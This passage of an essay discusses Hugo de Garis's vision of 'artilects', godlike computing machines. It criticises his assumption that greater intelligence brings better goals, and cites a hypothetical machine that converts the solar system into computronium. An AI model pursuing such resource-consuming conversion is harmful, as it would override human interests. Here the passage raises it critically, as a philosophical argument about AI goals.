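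De Garis calculated that a handheld object storing one bit on each atom could flip about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, which is also Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. He put the human brain at about 10¹⁶, so the object would be a trillion trillion times faster. He thought artilects could be as large as asteroids, and he considered creating something so far above humanity a goal of almost religious importance.

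A utilitarian would ask whether an artilect enjoyed its existence. De Garis valued the intelligence itself, so he did not need to find out what matter feels, but this left him with little to say about what the intelligence should do. A machine that had turned the solar system into computronium to recheck one theorem would be an artilect by any measure of computing power. He could reply that a godlike mind would find something better to do, but that assumes that greater intelligence brings better goals. Yudkowsky made the same assumption when he welcomed conversion in the 1990s, and had abandoned it before *The Artilect War* came out.
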